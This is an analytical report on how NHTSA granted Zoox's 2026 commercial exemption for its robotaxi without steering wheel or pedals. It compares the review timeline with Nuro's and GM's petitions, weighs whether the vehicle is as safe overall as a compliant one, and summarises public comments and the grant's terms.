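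A commercial exemption is also harder to withdraw than the demonstration exemption, which NHTSA could revoke at its discretion. To terminate or modify a commercial exemption, the agency must determine that the exemption no longer serves the public interest and the Safety Act, or that the company obtained it with false or misleading information. Any interested person may petition for termination or modification, and NHTSA must publish notice of any action it takes.

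### Why Zoox relied on equal overall safety

Zoox applied on the fourth basis alone. As an Amazon subsidiary, it would have had trouble claiming hardship, which requires an applicant to submit three years of balance sheets and income statements and show that complying with the standards would cause it substantial financial harm.

Although the exemption basis for new safety features looks more suitable for a self-driving car, NHTSA explained in the Nuro decision that it must compare the feature with the particular standard from which the company wants relief. Nuro's ADS and softer front end might make the vehicle safer, but they did not do the job of the equipment that the standard required. Under the basis for equal overall safety, NHTSA can consider the vehicle as a whole, which matters more for Zoox than for Nuro because Zoox wanted relief from parts of eight standards.

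The low-emission basis was an alternative because Zoox's car is electric. It also appears easier to satisfy, since it allows some loss of safety. Nuro had applied on that basis. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials, and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected, pointing out that the missing mirrors on Nuro's vehicle had nothing to do with its electric motor.

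NHTSA replied that the law requires no such connection, but added that established technologies such as battery power "cannot reasonably justify much, if any, lessening of safety". An electric robotaxi therefore gains little from the lower threshold. If the agency finds no loss of safety, its safety analysis is the same under both bases, and it granted Nuro's exemption under both. Zoox could have cited the low-emission basis as a fallback, but with little benefit.

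### Nuro's 471 days

Nuro's request was about as simple as one for a driverless vehicle could be. The company applied on 23 October 2018 for an exemption from three provisions of one standard, FMVSS No. 500, which covers low-speed vehicles. Its electric delivery vehicle, the R2X (later called the R2), had a top speed of 25 mph. Nuro wanted to leave out the mirrors and the standard windshield, and to keep the backup camera running while the vehicle drove forward.

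Nuro had also built a very similar vehicle, the R1, which it had certified as compliant and was using to deliver groceries in Scottsdale, Arizona. NHTSA could therefore compare the R2X with a compliant version of the same vehicle. Both would drive themselves and carry no people, so the agency only had to decide whether the mirrors, the glass and compliance with the camera rule would make the R2X any safer, and it concluded that they would not.

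Even so, NHTSA took almost five months to publish Nuro's petition. It then asked the public 39 questions, allowing 60 days for answers instead of the usual 30 because the issues were new, and received 24 comments. It also spoke with Nuro three times between April and August 2019, but said none of those conversations affected its decision. NHTSA (2020) announced the grant on 6 February 2020 and published it five days later.

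### General Motors' two petitions

General Motors (GM) had applied before Nuro, in January 2018, for an exemption for a car based on the Chevrolet Bolt, without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA asked for comments on both petitions on 19 March 2019. It decided Nuro's petition but not GM's. In October 2020, GM and its robotaxi subsidiary, Cruise, said they would withdraw the petition and submit a new one for the Cruise Origin, Reuters (2020) reported.

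GM filed the new petition on 17 February 2022. According to NHTSA's notice, GM asked to build up to 2,500 Origins a year that would not meet parts of six standards, citing both the low-emission basis and equal overall safety. Like Zoox, GM planned to keep every vehicle under its own or its subsidiary's control.

NHTSA opened the petition for comment after 154 days and extended the deadline after five requests for more time. Among the comments was a supplement from the City and County of San Francisco (2023) on how driverless cars were behaving on its streets. The city wanted NHTSA to require data on new hazards, such as near misses, as a condition of any approval. The Teamsters union asked the agency to reject the petition, partly to protect jobs. Shepardson reported for Reuters that NHTSA's acting head, Ann Carlson, had said in July 2023 that a decision would come "in the coming weeks".

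In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet, and California revoked the company's permit for driverless cars. In July 2024, GM dropped the Origin in favor of a new Bolt with ordinary controls. The Star's *GM slams brakes on self-driving vehicle without steering wheel* (2024) quotes GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, as saying, "We extinguish the regulatory risk." By then, the petition had been pending for 887 days without a decision from NHTSA.

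The accident gave NHTSA good reason to hesitate, but it does not explain the 19 months before it. The delay was also expensive for Cruise, which had started production. It had built hundreds of Origins, according to a Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News, and GM took a charge of $583 million over its decision to stop making them. An exemption might not have covered those cars, because of the rule on manufacturing dates then in force.

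A letter from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2022) shows that Ford had a petition open at the same time as GM. Ford's petition, GM's two and Nuro's make four, which is consistent with NHTSA's count of fewer than five by January 2025. A company planning a factory could reasonably conclude that NHTSA might never answer its petition.

### The changes of June 2025

On 13 June 2025, eight days after Zoox requested its demonstration exemption, NHTSA said it would change how it handled commercial applications. Automotive Dive reported that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said critics had been right to fault the process for "taking years". In a letter signed by its chief counsel, NHTSA (2025) promised to decide most requests "within months rather than years".

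NHTSA gave two reasons for the delays. Its staff had to keep asking applicants for more information, and they had been trying to write one set of operating conditions for the whole life of each vehicle. Writing permanent conditions is especially hard for a robotaxi, because a service may begin on slow streets in one district and later expand to faster roads in another city with new software. NHTSA would have to anticipate these changes before it approved the first car.

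NHTSA separated the decision to exempt a vehicle from the terms of its operation. The published grant contains a permanent condition that puts the vehicles under continuing oversight. A second document, the Operational Authorization, sets the current operating terms. NHTSA issues the first authorization with the grant so that the company can start immediately. The company can later ask for a new city or capability. The agency took this approach from AVEP and immediately began using it for commercial applications.

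The arrangement makes sense for software that changes every few weeks, but it speeds up the decision partly by postponing some of the work. Under it, people can comment on the application and suggest terms, but they do not see the authorization until NHTSA issues it. NHTSA plans to put later authorizations in the public docket, but its guidance does not provide for comments on them. A company could start with a small service that attracted little opposition and expand it without another round of public comment until renewal.

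### The guidance of July 2026

In the June 2025 letter, NHTSA said it expected to publish better instructions "shortly" to address the repeated questions. More than 13 months later, on 31 July 2026, it requested comments on interim guidance that included them. It published Zoox's exemption the same day, so Zoox seems to have prepared its application without the new instructions.

The guidance separates the information that the regulation requires from the information that NHTSA merely finds useful. For each standard, an applicant must identify the text it wants relief from and explain how its vehicle differs from one that complies. For a vehicle with an ADS, the agency suggests adding much more, such as:

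- how far the system has driven, in which places, and every incident that caused a death or injury;
- the shortest distance in which it can stop from its top speed;
- how many vehicles there are for each remote assistant on duty;
- how police and firefighters can move a vehicle;
- whether the company will charge fares.

The guidance isn't binding, and NHTSA warns that it may still have questions for an applicant that supplies everything on the list. The law firm Sidley welcomed the added clarity but thought the length of the list showed how much work an application still takes. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, from the law firm Baker Donelson, calls the Operational Authorizations, which NHTSA had already been using for a year, the most significant part of the guidance.

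Neither change altered the steps the statute requires. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA also invited suggestions for changing the regulation itself, within the limits Congress has set. These include the cap of 2,500 vehicles, which NHTSA cannot raise on its own.

### Zoox's application, step by step

NHTSA announced the application in the Federal Register on 25 September 2025, after 34 days. The notice, *Zoox, Inc.--Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2025), listed the eight standards and gave the location of a redacted copy of the application. NHTSA did not yet ask for comments, but said it would once it believed it had "adequate information to consider the merits".

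With Nuro and GM, NHTSA had announced each petition and opened it for comment in a single notice. It split the two steps for Zoox, which let the public read the application much earlier but did not mean the review was moving faster.

The agency then asked Zoox for more detail about the vehicle's design, its ADS and its operations. According to NHTSA's list of docket documents, Zoox's answers are dated 15 January 2026, 112 days after the September notice. The list does not include the date of the agency's questions, so it is unclear how much of that time Zoox spent preparing its reply.

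Six appendices dated 28 January followed. One was the owner's manual and another was an airbag label. Most of the others were for emergency crews, including training material for first responders, an emergency response guide and a rescue sheet. A public version of the confidential appendices is dated 3 March.

On 10 March Duffy announced that comments would open the next day. He spoke at a Washington forum where the chief executives of Zoox, Waymo and Aurora, a self-driving truck company, appeared on a panel. *NHTSA takes 'milestone' step toward robotaxi commercial deployment* (Schwab, 2026) quoted him calling the step "a major milestone" for the industry. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, was more guarded and said the agency did not "take this request lightly". Roy noted the same day that NHTSA had spent years on several earlier petitions without acting on them.

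NHTSA accepted comments for 30 days, until 10 April, and the Federal Register page lists 120. Nuro's petition drew a fifth as many in a comment period twice as long. The agency asked about the merits of Zoox's application and the terms it should set, but did not publish a long list of questions as it had for Nuro.

The comment period ended 71 days before a Zoox car drove into a fire scene in Las Vegas. NHTSA considers late comments when it can, but it did not reopen the period after the incident or the recall that followed, so the public had no formal opportunity to say whether the smoke problem should affect the decision. NHTSA announced the exemption on 30 July, 111 days after comments closed, and it took effect the next day.

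### Whether the process became faster

The table compares the two successful applications. It counts time up to the day NHTSA announced each decision and assumes that Nuro's comment period lasted exactly 60 days.

| Stage | Nuro, 2018–2020 | Zoox, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Application to first notice | 147 days | 34 days |
| First notice to request for comment | None; same notice | 167 days |
| Comment period | 60 days | 30 days |
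| End of comments to decision | 264 days | 111 days |
| Total | 471 days | 342 days |

NHTSA answered Zoox in a little over eleven months, 129 days (27 percent) less than it took to answer Nuro. This narrowly met the agency's promise of "months rather than years".

All of the time savings came after NHTSA asked for comments. Zoox waited 201 days for that request, longer than Nuro did and longer than GM did in 2022. NHTSA then saved 30 days by shortening the comment period and 153 days by reaching its decision faster.

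One would expect this pattern if the June 2025 changes worked. NHTSA was already using the Operational Authorization, which should shorten the last stage, when the agency would otherwise be drafting permanent conditions. The instructions should shorten the first stage by reducing the number of questions, but NHTSA had not yet issued its guidance.

But there are other explanations. NHTSA already knew Zoox's car unusually well from its investigation and the demonstration exemption. Nuro's petition was the first of its kind that the agency granted. Zoox also applied under an administration whose stated aims included commercial deployment. Both applications were pending during long federal government shutdowns (35 days for Nuro, 43 for Zoox), and it is hard to tell how much either shutdown slowed the work.

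Zoox's application was much harder to assess than Nuro's. It involved eight standards instead of one, including standards for protecting people in a crash, and Nuro's vehicle carried no people. NHTSA still decided it in less time, which is a real improvement. The improvement is especially clear in comparison with GM's petition for the Origin, a similar car on which NHTSA reached no decision in 29 months.

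The process became faster for Zoox, and the new way of setting terms probably helped. But Zoox's application alone doesn't show that NHTSA would move as quickly for a company it had not already studied. Robomart's application may be a better test. Robomart has applied for an exemption from FMVSS No. 500, the standard at issue in Nuro's case, to use a low-speed vehicle with no driver on board. NHTSA was still conducting its initial evaluation of that application and had not yet asked for comments when it announced Zoox's exemption in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

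## Whether the vehicle is as safe as one that meets the standards

NHTSA (2026) granted the commercial exemption after finding that Zoox's vehicle is, overall, at least as safe as one that meets every FMVSS. The finding applies to the whole vehicle, although the exemption covers only parts of eight standards. It is easy to accept for a mirror that nobody would use, but it needs more support for the windshield, which may have to protect passengers in a crash. NHTSA had no standard against which to measure the ADS.

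### The eight standards

Each of the eight standards contains many provisions, and Zoox must still meet the ones NHTSA did not exempt it from. The table shows the parts of the standards that matter most for its car.

| Standard | What it requires | What Zoox's car lacks | What takes its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 103, defrosting and defogging | A system that clears ice and mist from set areas of the windshield | A windshield defroster | Sensors that do not rely on a clear windshield |
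| No. 104, wiping and washing | Powered wipers and a washer that clear set areas of the windshield | Wipers | The same sensors |
| No. 108, lamps | Lamps of set colors, brightness and position, and certain controls for them | Probably a turn signal that the steering wheel cancels | The ADS operates the signals |
| No. 111, rear visibility | Mirrors, and a camera image of the area behind the car when it reverses | Mirrors, and a driver to look at the image | Cameras, radar and lidar covering all directions |
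| No. 135, brakes | Hand and foot controls, a warning light, and limits on stopping distance | A brake pedal and other manual brake controls | Electronic braking commanded by the ADS |
| No. 201, interior impact | Surfaces that soften a blow inside the cabin, including padded sun visors | Probably sun visors | Probably nothing, since there is no driver to shade |
| No. 205, glazing | Windshield glass of a specified strength and clarity | The required type of windshield glass | Another type of glass |
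| No. 208, crash protection | Seat belts, airbags, limits on injury in crash tests, and warning labels | Probably the airbag warnings that belong on sun visors | Probably a label elsewhere |

In 2022, NHTSA asked Zoox about the rule that turning the steering wheel back must cancel the turn signal. FMVSS No. 201 requires an energy-absorbing sun visor at each outer front seat, and No. 208 requires an airbag warning on that visor. Zoox included an airbag label as an appendix to its application. When NHTSA announced the exemption, it was also planning to rewrite the rules on sun visors, warning labels, lamps, mirrors and brakes.

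If these inferences are right, the names of two of the standards make the gaps sound more serious than they are. The vehicle may need an exemption from "occupant crash protection" only because it lacks a required sticker, not because it lacks airbags.

### Equipment for a driver

Zoox (2025) divided the equipment in dispute into "human operated controls" and "human driving visibility aids". Wipers, defrosters and mirrors are visibility aids, which protect people only because a driver looks through the windshield or into the mirror.

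The wiper standard requires wipers to clear at least 80, 94 and 99 percent of three areas of the windshield, the smallest being the most important. Their positions depend on where a driver's eyes would be. Zoox's car has no driver's seat, so nobody can locate these areas, and wiping them would not help an automated driving system that does not rely on a view through the windshield.

The vehicle's sensors still have to work in the rain, however. In its response to NHTSA's special order, Zoox (2022) described ordinary cameras, cameras that detect heat, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Together they give overlapping views in every direction. The overlap matters because each type of sensor has different weaknesses. For example, lidar can work in the dark, where a camera may work poorly, because it supplies its own light.

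Sensors are a sensible replacement for a windshield and wipers. NHTSA's Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) set performance requirements for wipers, but none specifies how far a sensor must detect objects in rain or how clean its lens must stay.

The same problem arises with rear visibility. A car's backup camera must show an area 10 feet wide and 20 feet long behind the car within two seconds of the driver selecting reverse. Congress ordered such rules mainly to protect small children. The picture is useful only if the driver looks at it and stops. An ADS has an advantage here because it can monitor every side of the car all the time.

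The 360-degree sensors can replace mirrors and a backup camera only if the ADS correctly interprets what they detect, as a fault in Zoox's software showed. Zoox recalled the software in May 2025 because it could lose track of a person lying next to a slow or stationary car. Backup cameras address the same danger, a person close to the car whom the driver does not notice. Zoox had fixed the fault more than a year before the grant.

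Lamps differ from wipers and mirrors because other road users depend on them. Even if a self-driving car doesn't need a steering wheel to cancel its turn signal, a cyclist still needs the signal to stop when the turn is over. A car that can drive in either direction must also show white light at whichever end is leading and red at the other. Inspectors can check both by watching the car, which is much easier than establishing whether the ADS will recognize a person on the ground.

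### The windshield and the cabin

The windshield is the clearest case in which a missing feature might hurt someone. NHTSA's inspectors had found that it was made of the wrong type of glass. A windshield has to be clear enough for a driver to see through, but it also has to help keep objects out and people in. Car windshields are normally laminated, with a plastic layer between two sheets of glass, so that they hold together when they break.

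How serious the gap is depends on which of these qualities the glass lacked, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's account of the inspection does not specify. Slightly more distortion than the standard allows would matter little in a car with no human driver, but glass that broke more dangerously or let a passenger through in a crash would be as serious a fault as in any other car.

Zoox's 2022 letter is weak evidence that the vehicle is as safe as one that meets the standards. In it, the company said that eighteen months of physical tests and evaluation had shown that the car met or exceeded all applicable performance requirements, but two years later inspectors found that it had the wrong windshield glass. This does not discredit all of Zoox's tests, but it is a reason to want the test results, not just the company's summary.

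Zoox's strongest argument for its cabin is what it calls a horseshoe airbag, designed to protect every rider. The seats face each other, so some passengers ride backward, and a conventional dashboard airbag would not suit that layout. The crash tests and airbag requirements in FMVSS No. 208 apply mainly to the outer front seats. In an ordinary car, people in the back usually have belts but no airbag in front of them. An airbag for all four riders could therefore give some of them more protection than the standard requires.

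Zoox also mentioned its sliding doors, which are less likely than swinging doors to hit a passing cyclist. In the same letter, it counted more than 100 safety innovations. That number doesn't measure how safe the car is, because a hundred small improvements may prevent fewer injuries than one good seat belt.

These features matter legally because the test concerns *overall* safety. A car can fall short of a compliant one on some standards if it does better elsewhere. Suppose that, in a given number of crashes, the windshield caused two extra serious injuries and the airbag prevented five. The car would be safer overall despite the worse glass. Without figures like these, it isn't obvious how to weigh a gain in one part of the vehicle against a loss in another.

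### Stopping without a pedal

The brake standard separates the equipment question from the performance question better than the other seven.

| Provision of FMVSS No. 135 | Can a car without manual controls meet it? |
|---|---|
| A foot control applies the service brakes | No |
| A hand or foot control applies the parking brake | No |
| The driver can see the brake warning light | No, because there is no driver |
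| With cold brakes, the car stops from 100 km/h (62 mph) within 70 meters (230 feet) | Yes, if an electronic command replaces the foot |
| After a failure in one hydraulic circuit or the power assistance, it stops from the same speed within 168 meters (551 feet) | Yes, if the brakes have a suitable backup |
| The parking brake holds the car on a 20 percent slope for five minutes | Yes |

For vehicles that cannot reach 100 km/h, the standard supplies a formula for the ordinary cold-brake test:

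S = 0.10V + 0.0060V²

S is the longest permitted stopping distance in meters, and V is the speed in kilometers per hour. At 100 km/h the formula gives 10 + 60 = 70 meters, as in the table. The first term is the distance a car covers in 0.36 seconds, which allows for the delay before the brakes reach full force. The second corresponds to an average deceleration of about 6.4 meters per second squared, roughly two-thirds of gravitational acceleration.

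The 70-meter (230-foot) limit is easy for modern cars, including electric ones, to meet. Many ordinary cars stop from 60 mph in less than 150 feet on a dry road. In its 2022 letter, Zoox claimed "more braking control and shorter stopping distances" because its vehicle's independent brakes and active suspension improve tire grip and weight distribution. Zoox gave no stopping distance in that passage and did not name the vehicle it was comparing its own with.

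For equal braking safety, the ability to brake after a partial failure matters more than stopping a few feet shorter in an ordinary stop. In most conventional cars, a driver whose power assistance fails can still slow the car by pressing harder on the pedal. A car without a pedal lacks that backup, so the electronic system that sends the braking command must keep working when one of its parts fails. Zoox wrote that it had duplicated functions so that the car would keep operating safely if certain systems became unavailable.

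Neither test measures whether the car brakes at the right moment, since the time a driver takes to notice a hazard does not count. At 45 mph, the highest speed limit of any road covered by Zoox's original demonstration exemption, the formula would allow a stopping distance of about 127 feet. A car at that speed travels 66 feet every second, so a one-second delay in recognizing a stopped truck would lengthen the total distance by about half without affecting the test result.

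Strong brakes can contribute to a crash if the software uses them at the wrong time. In March 2025, Zoox issued a recall over unnecessary hard braking. Motorcycles had hit two of its test cars from behind, though the cars would presumably have done well on a test track.

### Whether NHTSA had to leave the ADS out

In a passage of the grant that Axios quotes, NHTSA noted that no performance requirements exist for an automated driving system that replaces a human driver, and that the agency "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding whether to grant an exemption. Axios took this to mean that NHTSA must look narrowly at the vehicle, for example at whether it stops as quickly as one with a brake pedal, and not at the overall safety of the self-driving technology.

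The first half of NHTSA's statement is correct. The second half is harder to assess because it depends on what "higher" means. Zoox applied on a basis that requires the car's overall safety to be "at least equal" to that of compliant vehicles, so NHTSA had no authority under that test to demand that the car be safer than a compliant one. If the agency meant only this, the second half is also correct.

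It does not follow that NHTSA must ignore how the car drives when it decides whether the two are equal.

The practical argument for leaving the ADS out is that the exemption changes only the vehicle's equipment, so NHTSA should compare only that. In 2022 Zoox was testing its software in converted Toyota Highlanders, and it had a California permit to run them without a human driver in part of Foster City. An ordinary car that still meets the standards does not need a federal exemption for its ADS. If NHTSA had refused the exemption because the software drove badly, it would have kept that software out of the purpose-built robotaxi but not out of the Highlanders.

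The wording of section 30113 suggests a broader comparison. A company that relies on a new safety feature must show that the feature is at least as safe as the *standard*. To show equal overall safety, a company must supply a detailed analysis comparing its vehicle with "nonexempt *vehicles*". Congress presumably used different words for the two tests because it wanted different comparisons. If NHTSA looked only at the exempted provisions, the test of overall safety would be close to the test for new safety features.

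NHTSA can answer part of this objection. Zoox's car still has to meet all the other provisions, so it is reasonable to start with the ones from which Zoox wants relief. But the standards set minimum requirements, and two cars that meet the same minimum can differ greatly in safety. The law also does not specify whether the compliant car has a human driver, the same ADS or a different one. The quality of Zoox's ADS largely doesn't affect the comparison if both cars use it, but becomes the main question if the compliant car has a human driver.

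Even if both cars used the same ADS, the comparison would still depend partly on the software. Zoox can leave out mirrors only because its ADS detects what is behind the car by other means, so whether its sensors can replace mirrors depends on how well the ADS perceives the road. The Highlander also has a steering wheel and pedals, which an employee could use to move it if the ADS failed. A car without those controls depends more on its software.

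The stronger objection to NHTSA's statement comes from the separate public-interest finding, which must also take account of the Safety Act's purpose of reducing traffic accidents and the resulting deaths and injuries. It would be strange if NHTSA could consider innovation and jobs in making that finding but not whether the car is likely to hit people. Under the law, NHTSA also "may" grant an exemption, so it has some discretion even after an applicant has met the basic test.

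NHTSA used its broader powers when it set the terms of the exemption. In its Federal Register request for comments, it wrote that its power to set terms allowed it to make sure the exemption served the public interest and to oversee how the vehicles operated. The grant then made Zoox subject to Operational Authorizations that NHTSA may expand as the ADS matures, which suggests that the quality of the ADS was relevant to the exemption. The agency appears to have dealt with the software mainly by supervising Zoox after the grant, instead of requiring it to meet a driving standard beforehand.

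NHTSA has good reasons for this restraint. Standards under the Safety Act must be "stated in objective terms", and the agency normally adopts them after taking public comments. If it invented a driving test for each applicant, companies would not know in advance what they had to pass. The test would also apply only to cars with unusual equipment, while Waymo could keep expanding without taking it.

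So NHTSA could decline to write an ADS standard while deciding Zoox's case. But the statute does not bar the agency from refusing an exemption because of how a vehicle drives. If an applicant's cars had excellent brakes but regularly ran red lights, NHTSA could reasonably find that putting 2,500 more of them on the road each year was against the public interest, even without a numbered standard on red lights.

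Leaving review of the automated driving system for later moves much of the burden of producing evidence from Zoox to NHTSA. In an application, the company must show that its vehicle is safe enough before it begins commercial service. After that, NHTSA generally has to find a defect or another reason to intervene.

### The case for granting the exemption

Most supporters argued that the equipment missing from Zoox's car would serve no purpose in it. The R Street Institute (2026), a think tank that favors free markets and limited government, wrote that applying rules designed for human drivers to fully autonomous cars "does nothing to enhance safety". It wanted regulators to judge whether a design produces equal or better safety outcomes. It saw the exemption process as a middle path between banning new designs and letting manufacturers deploy them without accountability.

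R Street's argument is persuasive for wipers and pedals, but less so for the windshield glass, which protects people whether or not they drive. Judging a vehicle by outcomes such as crashes and injuries, as R Street prefers, would also require more than NHTSA's approach, because in a robotaxi those outcomes depend heavily on the automated driving system. A regulator that compared only mirrors, glass and stopping distances would still be judging the vehicle mostly by its design.

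In *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, expressed confidence that the car "meets (or exceeds) the performance requirements" of the existing standards. He also warned that features made for human drivers could interfere with the automated driving system if Zoox had to install them.

That warning bears on an awkward part of the legal test, which required Zoox to show that compliance would *prevent* it from selling an equally safe vehicle. An unused brake pedal might make the vehicle less safe, since a passenger could step on it. But Zoox could probably add windshield wipers without making the vehicle more dangerous, even though no driver would need them.

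Under a strict reading of "prevent", Zoox might therefore have failed the test for wipers. NHTSA evidently read the word more generously, because it granted relief from the wiper standard on this basis. Its reading makes practical sense, since a company cannot sell a car without wipers if the law requires them, and forcing it to add useless parts would not protect anyone. But under this reading the word "prevent" adds little to the test, because requiring compliance would prevent a company from selling any noncompliant design.

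For his larger argument, about the public interest, Crenshaw cited a 2023 study by the Chamber. It estimated that widespread use of autonomous passenger vehicles could prevent 1,442,000 accidents and 12,000 deaths a year and save $94 billion. Those deaths are about a third of annual US traffic deaths. The study assumed safe deployment across the country, so it cannot show that Zoox's vehicles are safe or that a few thousand of them would produce a measurable part of the benefit. Crenshaw also pointed to Chinese competition, which may be a reason to decide quickly but has no bearing on whether the two kinds of car are equally safe.

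Other supporters emphasized access to transportation. The American Council of the Blind (2026), which represents people who often cannot drive, backed the application. Petricone and Negatu (2026), writing for the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, said that autonomous vehicles reduce crashes caused by human error and help older people and people with disabilities get around.

NHTSA may count better mobility as a public benefit, but a compliant robotaxi can provide much of the same benefit, so the argument favors driverless services in general more than Zoox's design. The claim about human error also poses a problem for the narrow reading of NHTSA's authority. If the agency can grant an exemption because an ADS might save lives, it should also be able to refuse one because an ADS might injure people.

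### Objections and NHTSA's answers

The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026), a federation of transport unions, filed the most detailed opposing comment and asked NHTSA to deny the application in full. It cited the agency's own guidance that an exemption is not a way to excuse noncompliance merely because the standards are inconvenient or do not suit a manufacturer's preferred design. The same guidance suggests asking NHTSA to change the rules when a vehicle is very different from anything on the road. The unions feared that approving Zoox's application would set a de facto standard for the industry.

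NHTSA both granted the exemption and continued to rewrite the standards that assume a driver. Roy reported that its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, also expected the agency to develop the first federal standards for ADSs by the end of the Trump administration, which is in January 2029. NHTSA is doing that work with a group linked to the engineering organization SAE, and Axios reported that it would take three years, or until about August 2029.

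Zoox's exemption expires in July 2028, before either date, so its entire first term could pass without a federal standard for the system that drives the car. This supports the unions' complaint about governing by exemption. Under their alternative, though, Zoox would have had to wait years for rules that might arrive late.

The Inquirer reported that riders can open the car's doors with an emergency release and call for help on a touchscreen. Before NHTSA asked for comments, Zoox had also sent the agency a rescue sheet and training material for emergency crews. The unions argued that passengers might be trapped after a crash or system failure because the car has no driver controls, but driver controls such as a steering wheel don't open doors. A stronger objection would be that the release might not work after a severe crash or a loss of power, or that an injured or frightened passenger might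 not find it.

Their complaint about the lack of detail on the ADS's operational design domain, the combination of places, roads, speeds and weather in which it can drive safely, was stronger. The public had only a redacted copy of the application to comment on. The federation wanted NHTSA to review every change to those limits in advance. NHTSA responded with the Operational Authorization, which it must revise before Zoox can go beyond its limits. This meets much of the demand for federal control, but it did not help people who wanted to examine the limits before the comment period closed.

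The federation also warned that an intruder could interfere with the controls, and that cybersecurity risks like this exceeded those of human-driven vehicles. No FMVSS covers cybersecurity, and a Waymo car with a steering wheel also relies on software and remote connections. The objection is therefore strongest if NHTSA must compare Zoox's car with one driven by a human. Most of the extra risk disappears if the comparison is with a compliant robotaxi, although nobody inside Zoox's car could try to brake during an attack because it has no pedals.

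If NHTSA approved the application anyway, the unions wanted it to require Zoox to keep operational control of its cars and to report on its safety workforce, malfunctions and remote interventions. They also wanted a ban on marketing the cars to public transit agencies. Keeping operational control fits Zoox's existing plan to own and run the whole fleet. The marketing ban is less obviously related to whether the cars are as safe as ones that meet the standards, although it matters greatly to the bus and rail workers the federation represents.

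Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Funk and O'Neil that there "really was no data behind the promises" in Zoox's plan. The group's president, Cathy Chase, told Axios that there was no evidence yet that autonomous vehicles were safe and that somebody seemed to have "a finger on the scale" in favor of mass deployment.

R Street had urged NHTSA to approve the application in line with the data Zoox had supplied. R Street and Kurdock were partly addressing different questions. Test results for brakes or airbags could help show that the car is as safe as one with the required equipment, but they could not provide the evidence Kurdock thought was missing, that the ADS drives safely in traffic.

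NHTSA did not think it had the authority to require Zoox to meet a driving standard that does not exist, but that does not refute him. Morrison also answered by pointing to NHTSA's supervision. He called the agency the "cop on the beat", told Funk and O'Neil that it had responded to unsafe behavior with investigations and recalls, and said, according to Roy, that it could "pull the exemption if we see major safety issues".

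Those powers help only if NHTSA recognizes the problem in time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has pointed out that the crash reports companies must submit are a weak basis for judging robotaxis' safety. For now, neither Chase nor the supporters can use Zoox's public record to settle whether the vehicle is as safe as one that meets the standards.

MEMA, a trade association for vehicle suppliers, took a position between these groups. MEMA (2026) supported exemptions for new designs if evidence showed equal or greater safety. It also wanted NHTSA to replace rules that require particular hardware with rules that set the results a vehicle must achieve. Its examples included lighting rules based on older technology and crash protection rules written for forward-facing seats.

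Some of MEMA's legal support was weaker than its policy argument. MEMA relied on the exemption for developing or evaluating a new safety feature, but Zoox had applied on the basis of equal overall safety. MEMA also cited a 2019 NHTSA notice on replacing mirrors with cameras, which was an early request for information about changing the mirror rule. Those cameras showed images to a human driver, so the notice has little relevance to a car whose software has to interpret the images.

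MEMA's most useful request was for NHTSA to explain how it judges equal safety in unconventional vehicles, using transparent and objective criteria. MEMA suggested considering whether the vehicle serves the purpose of each standard, performs at least as well, and has "appropriate redundancy and fail-safe behavior". The last criterion goes beyond mirrors and brake pedals to include what the car does when its driving system fails.

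Baker Donelson saw the exemption and NHTSA's new guidance as part of a shift toward demonstrated overall safety and closer oversight. A company can use stopping distance to show that its brakes are as safe as those that meet the standard, but there will be no comparable federal measure for the automated driving system until NHTSA writes one.

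## What the July 2026 exemption changed

The commercial exemption removed the federal ban on fares and let Zoox add cars without asking NHTSA to approve each one. NHTSA kept control over where and how the cars run, but put those terms in a separate document, the Operational Authorization, which it can revise without reopening the exemption. Zoox set 10 August 2026 as the date for its first fares in Las Vegas. Rides in San Francisco were still free in December.

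### The two exemptions side by side

The 2026 terms in this table come from NHTSA's notice of the grant, Roy's report on it, Baker Donelson's summary of the conditions, and the agency's general guidance on commercial exemptions.

| | Demonstration exemption, August 2025 | Commercial exemption, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 49 U.S.C. 30114(a) | 49 U.S.C. 30113 and Part 555, on the basis of equal overall safety |
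| Fares | Barred | Allowed, with state and local approval |
| Sale of the cars | Only with NHTSA's permission | Not to the public |
| Vehicles | Individually listed cars; at first, no more than 50 on the road at once | Zoox's model, up to 2,500 in any 12-month period |
| Places | Foster City, San Francisco and Clark County, on routes that NHTSA withheld | Set through the Operational Authorization; Zoox must publish maps |
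| Duration | One year, to 4 August 2026 | Two years, from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 |
| Remote staff | Zoox employees | Must work in the United States |
| Software | Minimum version; permission for new capabilities | Notice of major software and hardware releases; permission for new capabilities |
| Reports | Crashes within one business day; citations and lane departures within five; many other events monthly | Crashes and other incidents within set deadlines; citations, lane departures and disengagements monthly |
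| Withdrawal | At NHTSA's discretion | The authorization at NHTSA's discretion; the exemption only on specified grounds |

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Roy that Zoox could deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years, so the total is 5,000. Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* gives that figure, but AutoTechInsight's *Zoox starts paid Las Vegas robo-taxi rides on Aug. 10 after exemption* reads as though 2,500 were the total for both years. The limit applies to any 12 months, so if Zoox put 2,500 cars into service in June 2027, it could not add another 2,500 that August.

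The annual limit does not yet restrict Zoox, which has about 100 cars, but it could if production grows. *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the company's factory in Hayward, California, can produce up to 10,000 vehicles a year and that Zoox recently leased two more buildings there. At full capacity, the factory would reach the limit in three months.

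The exemption covers eight standards, but not all of them in full. Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026) reports that NHTSA waived only certain windshield limits on abrasion and distortion and, for crash protection, only requirements about where the airbag warning label goes.

If Motor1's list is complete, the exemption waives only the rules on how clearly a person can see through the windshield, and Zoox must still meet the rules on how the glass breaks and what it withstands. That would address the concern that the glass might protect passengers less in a crash.

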